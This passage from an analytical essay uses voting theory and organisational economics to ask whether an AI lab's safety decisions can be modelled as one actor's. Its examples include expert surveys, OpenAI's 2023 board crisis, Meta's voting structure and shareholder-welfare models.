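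Single-peakedness is a strict requirement. With five options on a given line, a single-peaked ranking must put one of the two ends last, one of the two ends of the remaining line fourth, and so on, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 120 possible rankings. The options can be arranged on 60 different lines, counting mirror images as the same. If five people chose their rankings at random, the chance that one line would suit all of them is therefore at most 60 × (16/120)⁵, or about 0.25%. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) proves that voters' rankings are highly unlikely to fit one line when all rankings are equally likely, but finds that this is much more likely when the rankings resemble one another.

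Majority rule can still work when some members' preferences do not fit on one line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measure how close a group is to fitting on one line by the largest share of its members whose preferences are single-peaked on the same line. With three options and no ties in members' rankings, this share cannot fall below two thirds, which is the share in the three-bloc lab. In their simulations, the higher the share, the more often some option beat or tied with every other option.

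### What people in AI disagree about

Safety policies differ in more than how fast they let AI development proceed. A lab also decides whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. It can focus on preventing people from misusing the system or on preventing loss of control over it. Governments may care about staying ahead of other countries, and some people worry most that a few companies or officials will gain too much power.

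Concerns about misuse, concentrated power and revenue do not all fit on one scale from caution to speed. Suppose a lab with three directors can pause, sell access to a closed model, or publish the weights. A director who fears misuse ranks the pause first, closed access second and publication last. A director who fears concentrated power ranks publication first, the pause second and closed access last, because closed access leaves the company in sole control. A director who cares about revenue prefers closed access, then publication, then the pause. Each ranking is reasonable, but the majority preferences form a cycle, because two of the three directors prefer the pause to closed access, two prefer closed access to publication, and two prefer publication to the pause.

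Surveys can test whether real opinions are this tangled. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two thirds were academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when humanity should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The four answers ranged from "never" to as fast as possible, so this question roughly measures where respondents stand between caution and speed.

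Field found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated catastrophic risks, and wanted AGI sooner. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and favoured precaution. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This supports the first premise, because several separate beliefs correlate with the preferred pace of development.

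The fit is loose, however. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Opinions on whether AIs might have welfare that matters, which 57 per cent thought possible, were mostly unrelated to the other answers. Industry respondents agreed most that people overstate catastrophic risk (3.57, against 1.57 for safety researchers), yet they were the least inclined to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86, against 2.14). If opinions lay on a single line from caution to speed, we would expect the opposite. These averages come from very few people, though. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

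The survey was also unlikely to find some of the other dimensions, because none of its nine statements concerned published weights, national advantage or concentrated power. When Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the pressing danger was unethical corporations rather than evil AI. Someone with that view could favour caution, speed or anything in between.

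Disagreements about AI risk also seem to involve predictions more than values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies points of disagreement in AI debates. Across 7,477 pairs from the debate on existential risk, forecasts made up 25 per cent of the points of divergence but only 11 per cent of all premises. Value judgements made up 16 to 17 per cent of each. Causal models, or beliefs about how one thing would lead to another, made up 40 per cent of root disagreements and 29 per cent of premises.

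People who share the same values can still differ along several dimensions. One person may think misuse is likely and loss of control unlikely, while another thinks the reverse. A single number can describe their positions only if people who give higher estimates for one risk also give higher estimates for the other.

### What a second dimension does

Slantchev notes that most policies deal with several issues at once. Suppose a lab's policy has two parts, speed and openness, written as a pair of numbers with speed first. Bloc A's ideal point, the policy it likes best, is (0,0), slow and closed. Bloc B's is (4,0), fast and closed. Bloc C's is (2,3), moderate in speed and very open. Each bloc prefers policies nearer to its ideal point.

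| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (2,1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| (3,1) | 3.16 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

Blocs A and B prefer (2,0) to (2,1), A and C prefer (2,1) to (3,1), and B and C prefer (3,1) to (2,0). These majority preferences form a cycle even though each bloc has single-peaked preferences about speed when openness is fixed, and about openness when speed is fixed. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out that multidimensional versions of single-peakedness bring back both cycles and the incentive to misreport preferences.

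Every other policy can also be beaten. If a policy isn't on the straight line through A and B, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both blocs, so they will vote for the move. An unbeaten policy would therefore have to lie on the line through A and B, and for the same reason on the lines through B and C and through A and C. But these three lines form a triangle, so no point lies on all of them.

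Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when an unbeaten policy exists. Suppose an odd number of voters each prefer policies nearer to their own ideal point, and no two share an ideal point. A policy is then unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. With three voters, all three ideal points must therefore lie on one straight line. The line may slant, so a lab whose members disagree about both speed and openness can still have an unbeaten policy, as long as those who want more speed all want proportionately more openness, or all want proportionately less.

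Larger groups can meet Plott's condition without their preferred policies lying on one line, but a small change in one member's preference can break it. Suppose five directors prefer the policies (2,1), (0,1), (4,1), (2,0) and (2,3). The policy (2,1) is unbeaten, because any move away from it pleases at most one director in each opposite pair. If the last director's preference shifts slightly, from (2,3) to (2.5,3), three of the five prefer (2.1, 0.99) to (2,1), and the equilibrium disappears.

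In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that when majority voting has no equilibrium, meaning every policy loses to some other, a sequence of votes can lead from any policy to any other. The theorem assumes three or more voters and at least two policy dimensions. Each voter prefers policies nearer to their ideal point and votes for the option they prefer at every stage. McKelvey extended the result to more general preferences in 1979.

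Whoever sets the agenda could use three votes to move the lab from (2, 1) to a policy that every bloc likes less, without persuading anyone to change their preferences. Blocs B and C first replace (2, 1) with (3.5, 2). A and B then replace that with (4, 0), and A and C replace that with (0, 3.9). The final policy is 3.9 units from A, 5.6 from B and 2.2 from C, which is farther from each bloc than (2, 1) was.

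McKelvey's theorem guarantees that such a path exists, but it may be long. In this example, a single vote can move the policy further from the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle by at most twice the circle's radius, or about 2.1 units. If C's ideal point were (2, 0.3), so that the three blocs almost lay on a line, the limit would be about 0.3 units. An agenda setter would then need many votes to move the policy far, and the other blocs would probably notice. The first premise can therefore be slightly false without much harm, although a modeller should then describe a region where policy is likely to stay rather than a single favourite.

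### Settling one issue at a time

Many organisations restrict which packages members can propose and when. Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1979 how such restrictions can produce stability in a legislature. If separate committees handle separate issues, and amendments must stay within the issue under discussion, each vote concerns a single dimension and the median position on that dimension wins. He called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning a policy that no permitted proposal can defeat.

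In the two-dimensional lab, the blocs' favourite speeds are 0, 2 and 4, so the median is 2. Their favourite levels of openness are 0, 0 and 3, so the median is 0. If the blocs vote on the two issues separately, they settle on (2,0), although (3,1) would beat it if someone could propose both changes together. From outside, the lab looks like one actor whose ideal point is (2,0), but no bloc has that ideal point, because only C favours a speed of 2 and only A and B favour an openness of 0.

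The order of the two votes doesn't matter here because each bloc's favourite speed is the same however open the model is. That assumption may be unrealistic for AI. Someone who would publish the weights of a weak model may want to keep a strong model's weights secret, so their preferred openness depends on how fast the lab has moved. The outcome may then depend on which issue the lab settles first and on what members expect from the later vote.

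William Riker objected in 1980 that people who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change the rules. If a majority would prefer (3,1), it has a reason to abolish the separate votes, and the instability returns as a dispute about procedure. The objection is fair, but changing a procedure usually takes longer than passing a motion. The existing rules may be stable enough for a model of one release decision, though they are less secure over several years of a race, particularly in a young company that can reorganise itself in a week.

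A lab can also put disagreement on a single line by limiting the options. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences* mentions this possibility and calls its merits debatable. If a board can choose only zero, three, six or twelve months of testing, its members will probably have nearly single-peaked preferences. But the board then cannot consider a short test followed by a restricted launch, so whoever wrote the list has already decided part of the policy.

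### Whether discussion creates a shared line

Discussion might help people see a complicated choice in the same terms. List and colleagues use "meta-agreement" to mean agreement about the relevant dimension, rather than about the right decision. In their example, people discussing energy come to see coal as cheap but dirty, wind power as clean but expensive, and natural gas as in between. Each person can then choose a favourite trade-off between cost and the environment and rank the options by how close they are to it.

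List and colleagues tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls, which are weekend events for a random sample of citizens. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question competing experts, and they answer the same questions before and after. The polls covered thirteen issues with three to five options each. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked on one line, and compared that share before and after the discussion.

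The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points, but the gain depended on how much attention the issue had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 |

Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, so the change did not come from people converging on the same option. Participants who knew more at the end showed larger gains (15 points, against 5 for those who knew less), which suggests people were learning about the issue and not just copying politicians they liked.

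It is not obvious which row of the table fits an AI lab. Its staff have argued about safety for years, so they know the issue well and another meeting might change little. Well-known issues had a high starting share, which may be somewhat reassuring, but they had only three options each, which guarantees a share of about two thirds if there are few ties.

Whether disagreement lies on one line also depends on the options. List and colleagues saw the largest gain in the proportion of participants whose rankings fit one line, from 52 to 80 per cent, on a plan for towns to share tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. When participants ranked broad goals for an electricity company, such as low cost, reliability and environmental quality, the proportion after a weekend of discussion was still only 33, 36 and 58 per cent in the three polls. The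 question of how long to pause AI development resembles the tax question, while an argument over misuse, openness and national advantage looks more like the electricity goals.

Discussion can also create irrational group preferences instead of removing them. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that this tended to happen in computer simulations of rational deliberation when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement.

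Experts on AI may well have such a bias. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article, and found only small changes in their views, with no clear difference between the texts. This is weak evidence, because five minutes of reading is very different from a weekend of discussion. People in a lab also have careers and shares at stake, unlike randomly chosen citizens discussing their local airport.

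### How often majorities cycle

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale into rankings, then compared every pair of options. They found no cycle at the top among 212 parliamentary elections and one among 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. It disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

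In four elections, one option beat every other, but some of the lower-ranked options formed a cycle. Of the 8,099 sets of three options examined, only five (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle, far below the 8.8 per cent that random rankings would produce in a large electorate.

Their explanation holds if voters seldom rank the middle option last, even if preferences are not perfectly single-peaked, as they almost never are in a large electorate. In the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put the centrist party D66 last among the three leading parties in the comparison, and about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences over them. Two of the three majorities were very narrow, but a cycle would have needed many more voters with one particular ranking, which only about 5 per cent of respondents held.

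Most of these electorates were also divided along more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella needed two underlying factors to describe voters' ratings in 34 per cent of the elections, and three in another 49 per cent. This is the best available evidence that a second dimension does not necessarily lead to a cycle.

Other data also indicate that cycles are unusual but possible. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that value-restricted preferences occur quite often. Preferences are value-restricted if, among any three options, there is at least one that no voter ranks first, that no voter ranks second, or that no voter ranks last. This rules out cycles when the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a real cycle in a poll on whom Danish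 voters wanted as prime minister. A 2014 literature survey cited by Barbaro and Kurella described the practical importance of cycles as still unsettled, but Barbaro and Kurella's own data have since made the evidence that cycles are rare much stronger, at least for national elections.

A lab differs from an electorate in two relevant ways. Parties spend decades teaching voters to think in terms of left and right, whereas nobody has organised opinion about AI safety for that long. Voters also choose from a short, fixed list of parties, while anyone at a lab who dislikes the leading proposal can suggest a slightly different mix of speed, access and safeguards. McKelvey's theorem depends on that freedom to propose new packages. The election results give good reason to expect a clear majority winner when a lab's directors vote on three or four fixed options, but much less reason to expect that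 winner to survive if the directors can keep changing the options.

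## Decision by one leader

If one person makes every safety decision at a lab, there are no votes to cycle and no agenda to manipulate. Analysts can therefore defend the unitary actor by pointing to a chief executive or a president. The argument has four premises:

- One person decides the group's policy.
- That person's ranking of the options is complete and transitive.
- Subordinates carry out the decision.
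- The person stays in office for as long as the model applies.

If all four conditions hold, the group acts according to its leader's ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its ban on dictators is a standard of fairness that a company has no duty to meet.

A single leader can still have circular preferences. Suppose a chief executive judges policies by safety, revenue and relations with government, and prefers whichever of two policies does better on at least two of these. If those criteria rank the options as the three blocs did, her preferences form the same cycle. She can escape it by weighing how much better one option is than another, as most people probably do when the stakes are high. The other three premises depend more on the organisation around her.

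### A leader who can only say no

*The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's theory of when states start wars, assumes a strong leader. *Advice and Consent* (Haney, Herzberg and Wilson, 1992) traces this assumption to Arrow. Bueno de Mesquita reasoned that because people can manipulate agendas, a state acts purposefully only if its decision makers agree or one of them decides alone. They seldom agree about war, so he assumed that a single leader has to approve it. He called such leaders dictators only in the sense that they can block a war, even though they may be unable to start one.

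A lab's leader can hold a veto and still not get the policy she ranks first. Suppose a chief executive prefers a limited release to a full release, and a full release to a pause. She can block any proposal but relies on her teams to make them. If they propose only a full release, she accepts it because she prefers it to a pause, and an outsider may wrongly conclude that it was her first choice.

Haney and colleagues tested how much influence a veto gives a leader. In each of their experiments at Indiana University, five students acted as advisers and a sixth as leader. Policies were points on a two-dimensional map, and each student earned more money the closer the final policy was to their favourite point. The advisers made proposals and voted on them. The leader accepted or vetoed whatever passed and chose when to stop. The groups made 32 decisions.

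In half of these decisions, one policy could beat every other in a majority vote among the five advisers. When a simple majority could send a proposal to the leader, the final policy was, on average, about a quarter of the way from the majority's choice to the leader's favourite. When four advisers had to agree, it was about a fifth of the way. The leaders had some influence, but the results were much closer to what the advisers would have chosen without them.

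In the other half, no policy could beat every other policy among the advisers, and requiring consensus hurt the leader. It raised the average distance between the final policy and the leader's favourite from about 125 units to about 182, on a map 300 units wide. Because so much agreement was needed, often no other proposal passed after the first.

Leaders rarely missed an opportunity. In 27 of the 32 decisions, no proposal available at the end could have won over both the leader and enough advisers. The main constraint on leaders was that the advisers chose the proposals. A few leaders behaved oddly. One got almost exactly the policy he wanted, vetoed the next 15 proposals and then accepted one that cost him $11.62.

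These experiments understate the power of most chief executives, who can make proposals themselves and dismiss people who bring bad ones. Haney and colleagues also deliberately gave the leader preferences far from the advisers'. They expect real leaders to choose like-minded advisers, which would produce the same results as a unitary actor. They conclude that assuming a unitary actor does little harm to models of whether a state goes to war, although advisers do affect the decision. By the same reasoning, a chief executive's preferences may be a good guide to whether a lab releases a model, but a worse guide to which safeguards it chooses, since specialists usually draw up the options.

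### Kennedy and his advisers

In Allison's model of bureaucratic politics, a president is one powerful bargainer among several. Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would need to bargain with officials whom he appointed and can command or dismiss at any time. They see little sign of bargaining among President Kennedy's advisers during the missile crisis, and Allison's own evidence suggests that the participants thought Kennedy was in charge. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, failed to persuade Kennedy to order an air strike and came away certain that the decision was Kennedy's. If the blockade had been a compromise that nobody intended, we would expect Kennedy to have preferred something else, but Allison offers no evidence that he did.

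This is a good argument that Kennedy chose among the options in front of him, but it explains less about how those options reached him. Allison suggested that an organisation can steer a leader by offering one realistic option between two extremes.

Bendor and Hammond also say that a president may have to bargain with officials whose allies elsewhere, especially in Congress, can make trouble for him. He may also have to bargain with officials who know more than he does about whether there is a problem, what to do about it, or how to carry out his decision. He can reduce their advantage in knowledge by using many sources of information and paying close attention. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

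A lab may therefore act as one person on the matters its chief executive follows closely, and as several people on everything else. She might spend a week deciding whether to release the company's best model and never hear that someone cut a safety test from ten days to three. Even close attention is not always enough. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Kennedy reportedly remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word.

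### What it costs to overrule people

A leader who knows exactly what her subordinates are doing may still not overrule them, because doing so takes time and goodwill. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) models an agency in which a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can change it at a cost. The boss and the subordinate both have transitive preferences, but the agency's choices can form a cycle.

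Suppose a lab's chief executive wants six months of testing before a release and the head of product wants none. The head of product moves first. The chief executive loses one unit of utility for each month of testing short of six, and four units if she overrules him.

| Testing times available | Proposal | Her gain from overruling, before the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 months | 0 | 3 | 0 months |
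| 3 or 6 months | 3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 0 or 6 months | 0 | 6 | 6 months |

When only two options are available, the lab chooses no testing over three months of testing, three months over six, and six months over none. When all three are available, the head of product proposes three months, because the leader would accept three but would overrule a proposal of none in favour of six. If a deadline then rules out six months, the head of product can propose none without being overruled. The lab switches from three months to none because it lost an option it would not have chosen, and no utility function can represent that.

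The lab's behaviour is still predictable. If the lab can test for any length of time, the head of product proposes two months, the shortest period that the chief executive will not bother to change. If she wanted four months or less, he could propose no testing and she would let that stand. Replacing a chief executive who wants one month of testing with one who wants four would therefore make no difference, because the lab would do no testing under either.

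Jo mainly studied how a legislature should choose an agency, and found that the agency whose members' views are closest to the legislature's is not always the best choice. The same applies to a board that wants four months of testing. If it appoints a chief executive who agrees, the lab does no testing, but if it appoints one who wants eight months, the lab tests for four. An outsider who inferred the board's preference from that second chief executive's views would overestimate it by four months.

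The example depends on how much the chief executive loses by overruling. If that loss were below three units, the chief executive would get six months in every row of the table where six is available and three months in the remaining row, and the cycle would disappear. Compliance is therefore easiest to assume for decisions that matter a lot to the leader. To go further, a modeller has to look inside the organisation. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, prefer to model individuals because this gives specific, testable mechanisms. They concede that treating an agency as a whole can explain its overall performance well, and that they still need to show how relationships between individual bosses and subordinates combine to form an organisation.

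### Two teams with the final say

Leaders also delegate authority on purpose, usually to people who know more than they do. If two teams each have the final say over some pair of options, Sen's theorem applies, and the lab's preferences can form a cycle. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) had in mind personal matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you whatever other people prefer.

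Sen's example uses the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In Econlib's retelling, Mr Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Mr Lewd most wants Mr Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the group's ranking forms a cycle.

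Sen's theorem applies even when a leader delegates very little. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a lecture on the result, gives a version in which each person's authority works in only one direction. A security team that can insist on a restriction but cannot lift one would have enough authority. The lecture also notes that this condition excludes a dictator, so a chief executive who really gives two teams the final say is no longer the only person who decides.

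Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller applied the theorem to organisations in *A Social Choice Perspective on Authority and Expertise in Bureaucracy* (1985), replacing Sen's individuals with divisions. Suppose a lab's security team decides whether outside users must pass identity checks, and its product team decides whether to delay a launch for another month of testing. The two teams rank the four possible outcomes like this.

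| Outcome | Security team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, with checks | 1st | 4th |
| Delay, without checks | 2nd | 2nd |
| No delay, with checks | 3rd | 3rd |
| No delay, without checks | 4th | 1st |

The security team imposes checks because it prefers them whether or not the launch is delayed, and the product team launches at once because it prefers that with or without checks. The two teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, so the lab launches immediately with checks even though both teams would prefer a delayed launch without them.

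If we treat each team's decisions and the teams' shared preferences as the lab's own, the lab's preferences are also circular. The lab prefers a delayed launch without checks to an immediate launch with checks, because both teams do. It prefers an immediate launch with checks to a delayed launch with checks, because the product team decides the timing. And it prefers a delayed launch with checks to a delayed launch without them, because the security team decides on checks. Saari attributes this kind of cycle to the information lost when one party has the final say. For example, the security team's opinion about timing does not count when the product team decides it.

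In this lab, that opinion matters most, because the security team cares more about the delay than about the checks, while the product team has the opposite priorities. If the chief executive swapped their powers, the security team would order a delay, the product team would drop the checks, and both would get their second choice. But she gave the security team control of the checks because it understands them. Hammond and Miller's point about expertise is a difficulty here, since the team that knows most about a decision may not be the one that cares most about it.

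The leader could also take back the authority she gave away and impose the better outcome herself, or let the teams make a deal and punish whichever broke it. Any of these would bring the lab closer to a unitary actor. If she does nothing, the lab's behaviour may be steady, but a rival who infers its preferences from that behaviour will conclude that it likes an immediate launch with checks best. The rival would then expect the lab to refuse an agreement to delay launches and drop the checks, although both teams would welcome it.

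### Who decided at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership dispute in November 2023 tested who decides at a lab and for how long. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its six-member board included the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend, and the board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

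More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, although as a director he had supported the dismissal three days earlier. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Its first chair was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. The other initial members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board.

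A rival that predicted OpenAI's behaviour from Altman's preferences on 16 November 2023 would have needed a different model four days later, after the board had replaced him with Emmett Shear. Shear had written that September that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two. He led the company too briefly to affect any release, but if the staff had accepted him, one board decision could have replaced the preferences the rival was planning around.

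The board had the legal power to choose the leader, and the employees had no vote. But the employees had an ally outside the organisation that could hire nearly all of them, and Bendor and Hammond say that outside allies make subordinates powerful. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the employees who threatened to follow him.

The attempt to remove Altman failed within five days and left him stronger, but this is limited evidence that he had been the real decision maker all along. The staff supported him in a dispute about his job, and they had their own reasons, including a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis put at risk. Their letter does not show whether they would have backed him in a dispute about a dangerous model. The dismissal may not have been about safety policy. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for the new board, attributed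 it in March 2024 to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's power comes from its special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors, not from the size of its shareholding.

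The foundation also kept a Safety and Security Committee that could stop a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Almost all the other directors sat on both, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree often.

This arrangement reverses Bueno de Mesquita's assumption, because the chief executive can propose a release but the committee can block it. Altman's opposition is probably enough to prevent a release, but if he wants one, a modeller also has to consider what the committee thinks and how reluctant its members would be to use their power. They might be very reluctant, since three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

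### Voting control at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, fits the argument better. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns only about an eighth of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 61 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and he has had enough votes to defeat the proposals. If Meta's directors tried to dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he could vote them out.

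Disagreement inside Meta therefore has less effect on who is in charge. Yann LeCun, for many years its chief AI scientist, publicly argued that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence while the company spent heavily on them. Zuckerberg did not need to win the argument or make a deal with him, and in November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

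A leader's preferences can change even when their control is secure. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of releasing AI models openly. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The two positions may be consistent, since the same set of preferences could favour openness for weak models and secrecy for strong ones. But a rival that assumed in 2024 that Meta would always publish its best models would have been relying on a preference that Zuckerberg could change by himself.

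He was clearer about speed, saying in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence was the greater risk. The board and investors might not let most chief executives make such a bet. Zuckerberg controls the votes, so his own opinion is a much better guide to what the company will do, though he could change his mind.

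Voting control also does not mean that Zuckerberg knows what Meta's tens of thousands of employees are doing. In August 2025, Reuters reported that internal guidelines approved by legal, policy and engineering staff had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said the passages were errors inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. Zuckerberg's share of the vote is not evidence that he chose those passages, whatever he knew about them.

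A modeller can reasonably assume that one person at a company like Meta has the final say and will keep it, but this may not hold for safety decisions too small or too technical to reach that person. At a company whose chief executive answers to a board, one person may decide most things for years, as long as the directors, staff and main investors remain supportive. The assumption of a single decision-maker is therefore least reliable at such a company during a serious dispute about safety, which is when it matters most in a race model. A president managing a crisis has authority much like a founder's, although for a limited term, and officials are more likely to act independently once the president's attention moves elsewhere.

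## Shared goals and competitive pressure

Disagreement inside a lab does not affect its policy if everyone with influence wants the same result, or if competition leaves the lab only one viable policy. Economists have developed both arguments for ordinary companies. Either would let a modeller treat a lab as one actor without finding a leader who controls it.

### Why owners might agree

People who own a company together may differ in their patience, tolerance for risk and expectations. In 1930 the economist Irving Fisher showed that owners who differ in patience can still agree on how to run the company, and later economists extended his result to risk. The result, known as Fisher separation, assumes that markets are complete, meaning that people can buy and sell claims to money payable at any future date and in any circumstances. It also assumes that the company is a price-taker, meaning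 that nothing it does changes the prices at which people trade.

Suppose a lab has a cautious plan that will earn $100 million next year whatever happens, and a bold plan that will earn $160 million if regulators approve a model and nothing if they refuse. A claim that pays one dollar next year only if they approve costs 60 cents today, and one that pays a dollar only if they refuse costs 30 cents. Holding both guarantees a dollar, so a certain dollar next year costs 90 cents today. The cautious plan is therefore worth $90 million today and the bold plan $96 million.

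An owner of a tenth of the lab should want the bold plan even if she expects approval to be refused. Her share would pay $16 million on approval, and she can sell that claim today for $9.6 million. Invested without risk, the proceeds would give her about $10.7 million next year, compared with $10 million under the cautious plan.

Let V be the company's market value, s the fraction an owner holds and W the rest of her wealth. She can afford any spending plan that costs no more than W + s × V, so a higher V lets her afford everything she could before and more. Every owner therefore ranks the company's policies by V. Since V is a number, that ranking is complete and transitive.

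Neither assumption fits a leading AI lab well. Nobody can buy a claim that pays out after a disaster severe enough to close the markets, so an owner who fears such a disaster can't insure herself against it. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so each has some control over prices. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars may want lower prices even if profit falls, and one who works there may want higher wages. Similarly, a software company that owns part of a lab and builds its products on the lab's models may want the lab to charge less for them, even if the lab's profit falls.

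### When the company harms others

The argument also assumes that W stays the same whatever the company does. Suppose that releasing a model would add $10 billion to a lab's value and cost other companies an expected $15 billion, perhaps through cyberattacks. An investor who owns 1 per cent of the lab and nothing else gains $100 million. A pension fund that owns 1 per cent of every company gains the same $100 million and loses $150 million. The investor approves of the release and the fund objects, although both care only about money.

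Owners may also disagree because some care about other people. In Hart and Zingales' model, each owner puts a weight λ on the harm a company does to others, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. An owner votes for the more harmful policy only if its extra profit exceeds λ times its extra harm. In the example, owners vote for the release if 10 > 15λ, so if their λ is below two thirds. The same threshold applies to selfish investors if λ stands for their share of the other companies divided by their share of the lab.

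Owners still agree, whatever their λ, if the less harmful policy is also the more profitable one, or if the harmful policy's extra profit is larger than the harm. They disagree when the harmful policy is more profitable for the company but its extra profit is smaller than the harm to everyone else. Many of the hardest safety decisions are probably of this kind.

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should generally make as much money as they can within the basic rules of society, and leave good works to their owners. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because shareholders can donate their own dividends. They reject it when a company's profits are inseparable from the damage it does and its owners cannot undo that damage afterwards. Shareholders could not, for instance, use their dividends to recover the weights of a dangerous model after a lab had published them.

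Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. An investor may therefore pay full price for shares in a company whose policy she would have voted against. If that is right, a high share price is not evidence that a lab's owners approve of its safety policy.

Owners can disagree in this way and still have coherent collective preferences. Suppose three owners with equal votes have λ values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and a limited release is also possible. The last three columns show each policy's value to each owner, in billions of dollars.

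| Policy | Value added | Harm to others | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Limited release | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Majorities prefer limited release to full release and full release to no release, as does the middle owner. As λ rises, an owner may switch from the more harmful of two policies to the less harmful one, but never back. On any pair of policies, everyone on one side of the middle owner therefore votes as she does, and together they form a majority. So the group's whole ranking matches hers, which is more than Black's theorem guarantees.

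A modeller could therefore keep a unitary actor but replace its goal of maximising market value with the middle owner's concern for others. This requires the owners to agree about the profits and harms in the table. If one mainly fears misuse and another mainly fears loss of control, the owners' collective preferences can become cyclic again.

Owners also seldom vote on such matters. Hart and Zingales want them to vote more often. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* summarises their reasoning that shareholders who care only about profit can vote down any proposal that would reduce it. Some shareholders do seem to care about more than profit. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower a company's market value.

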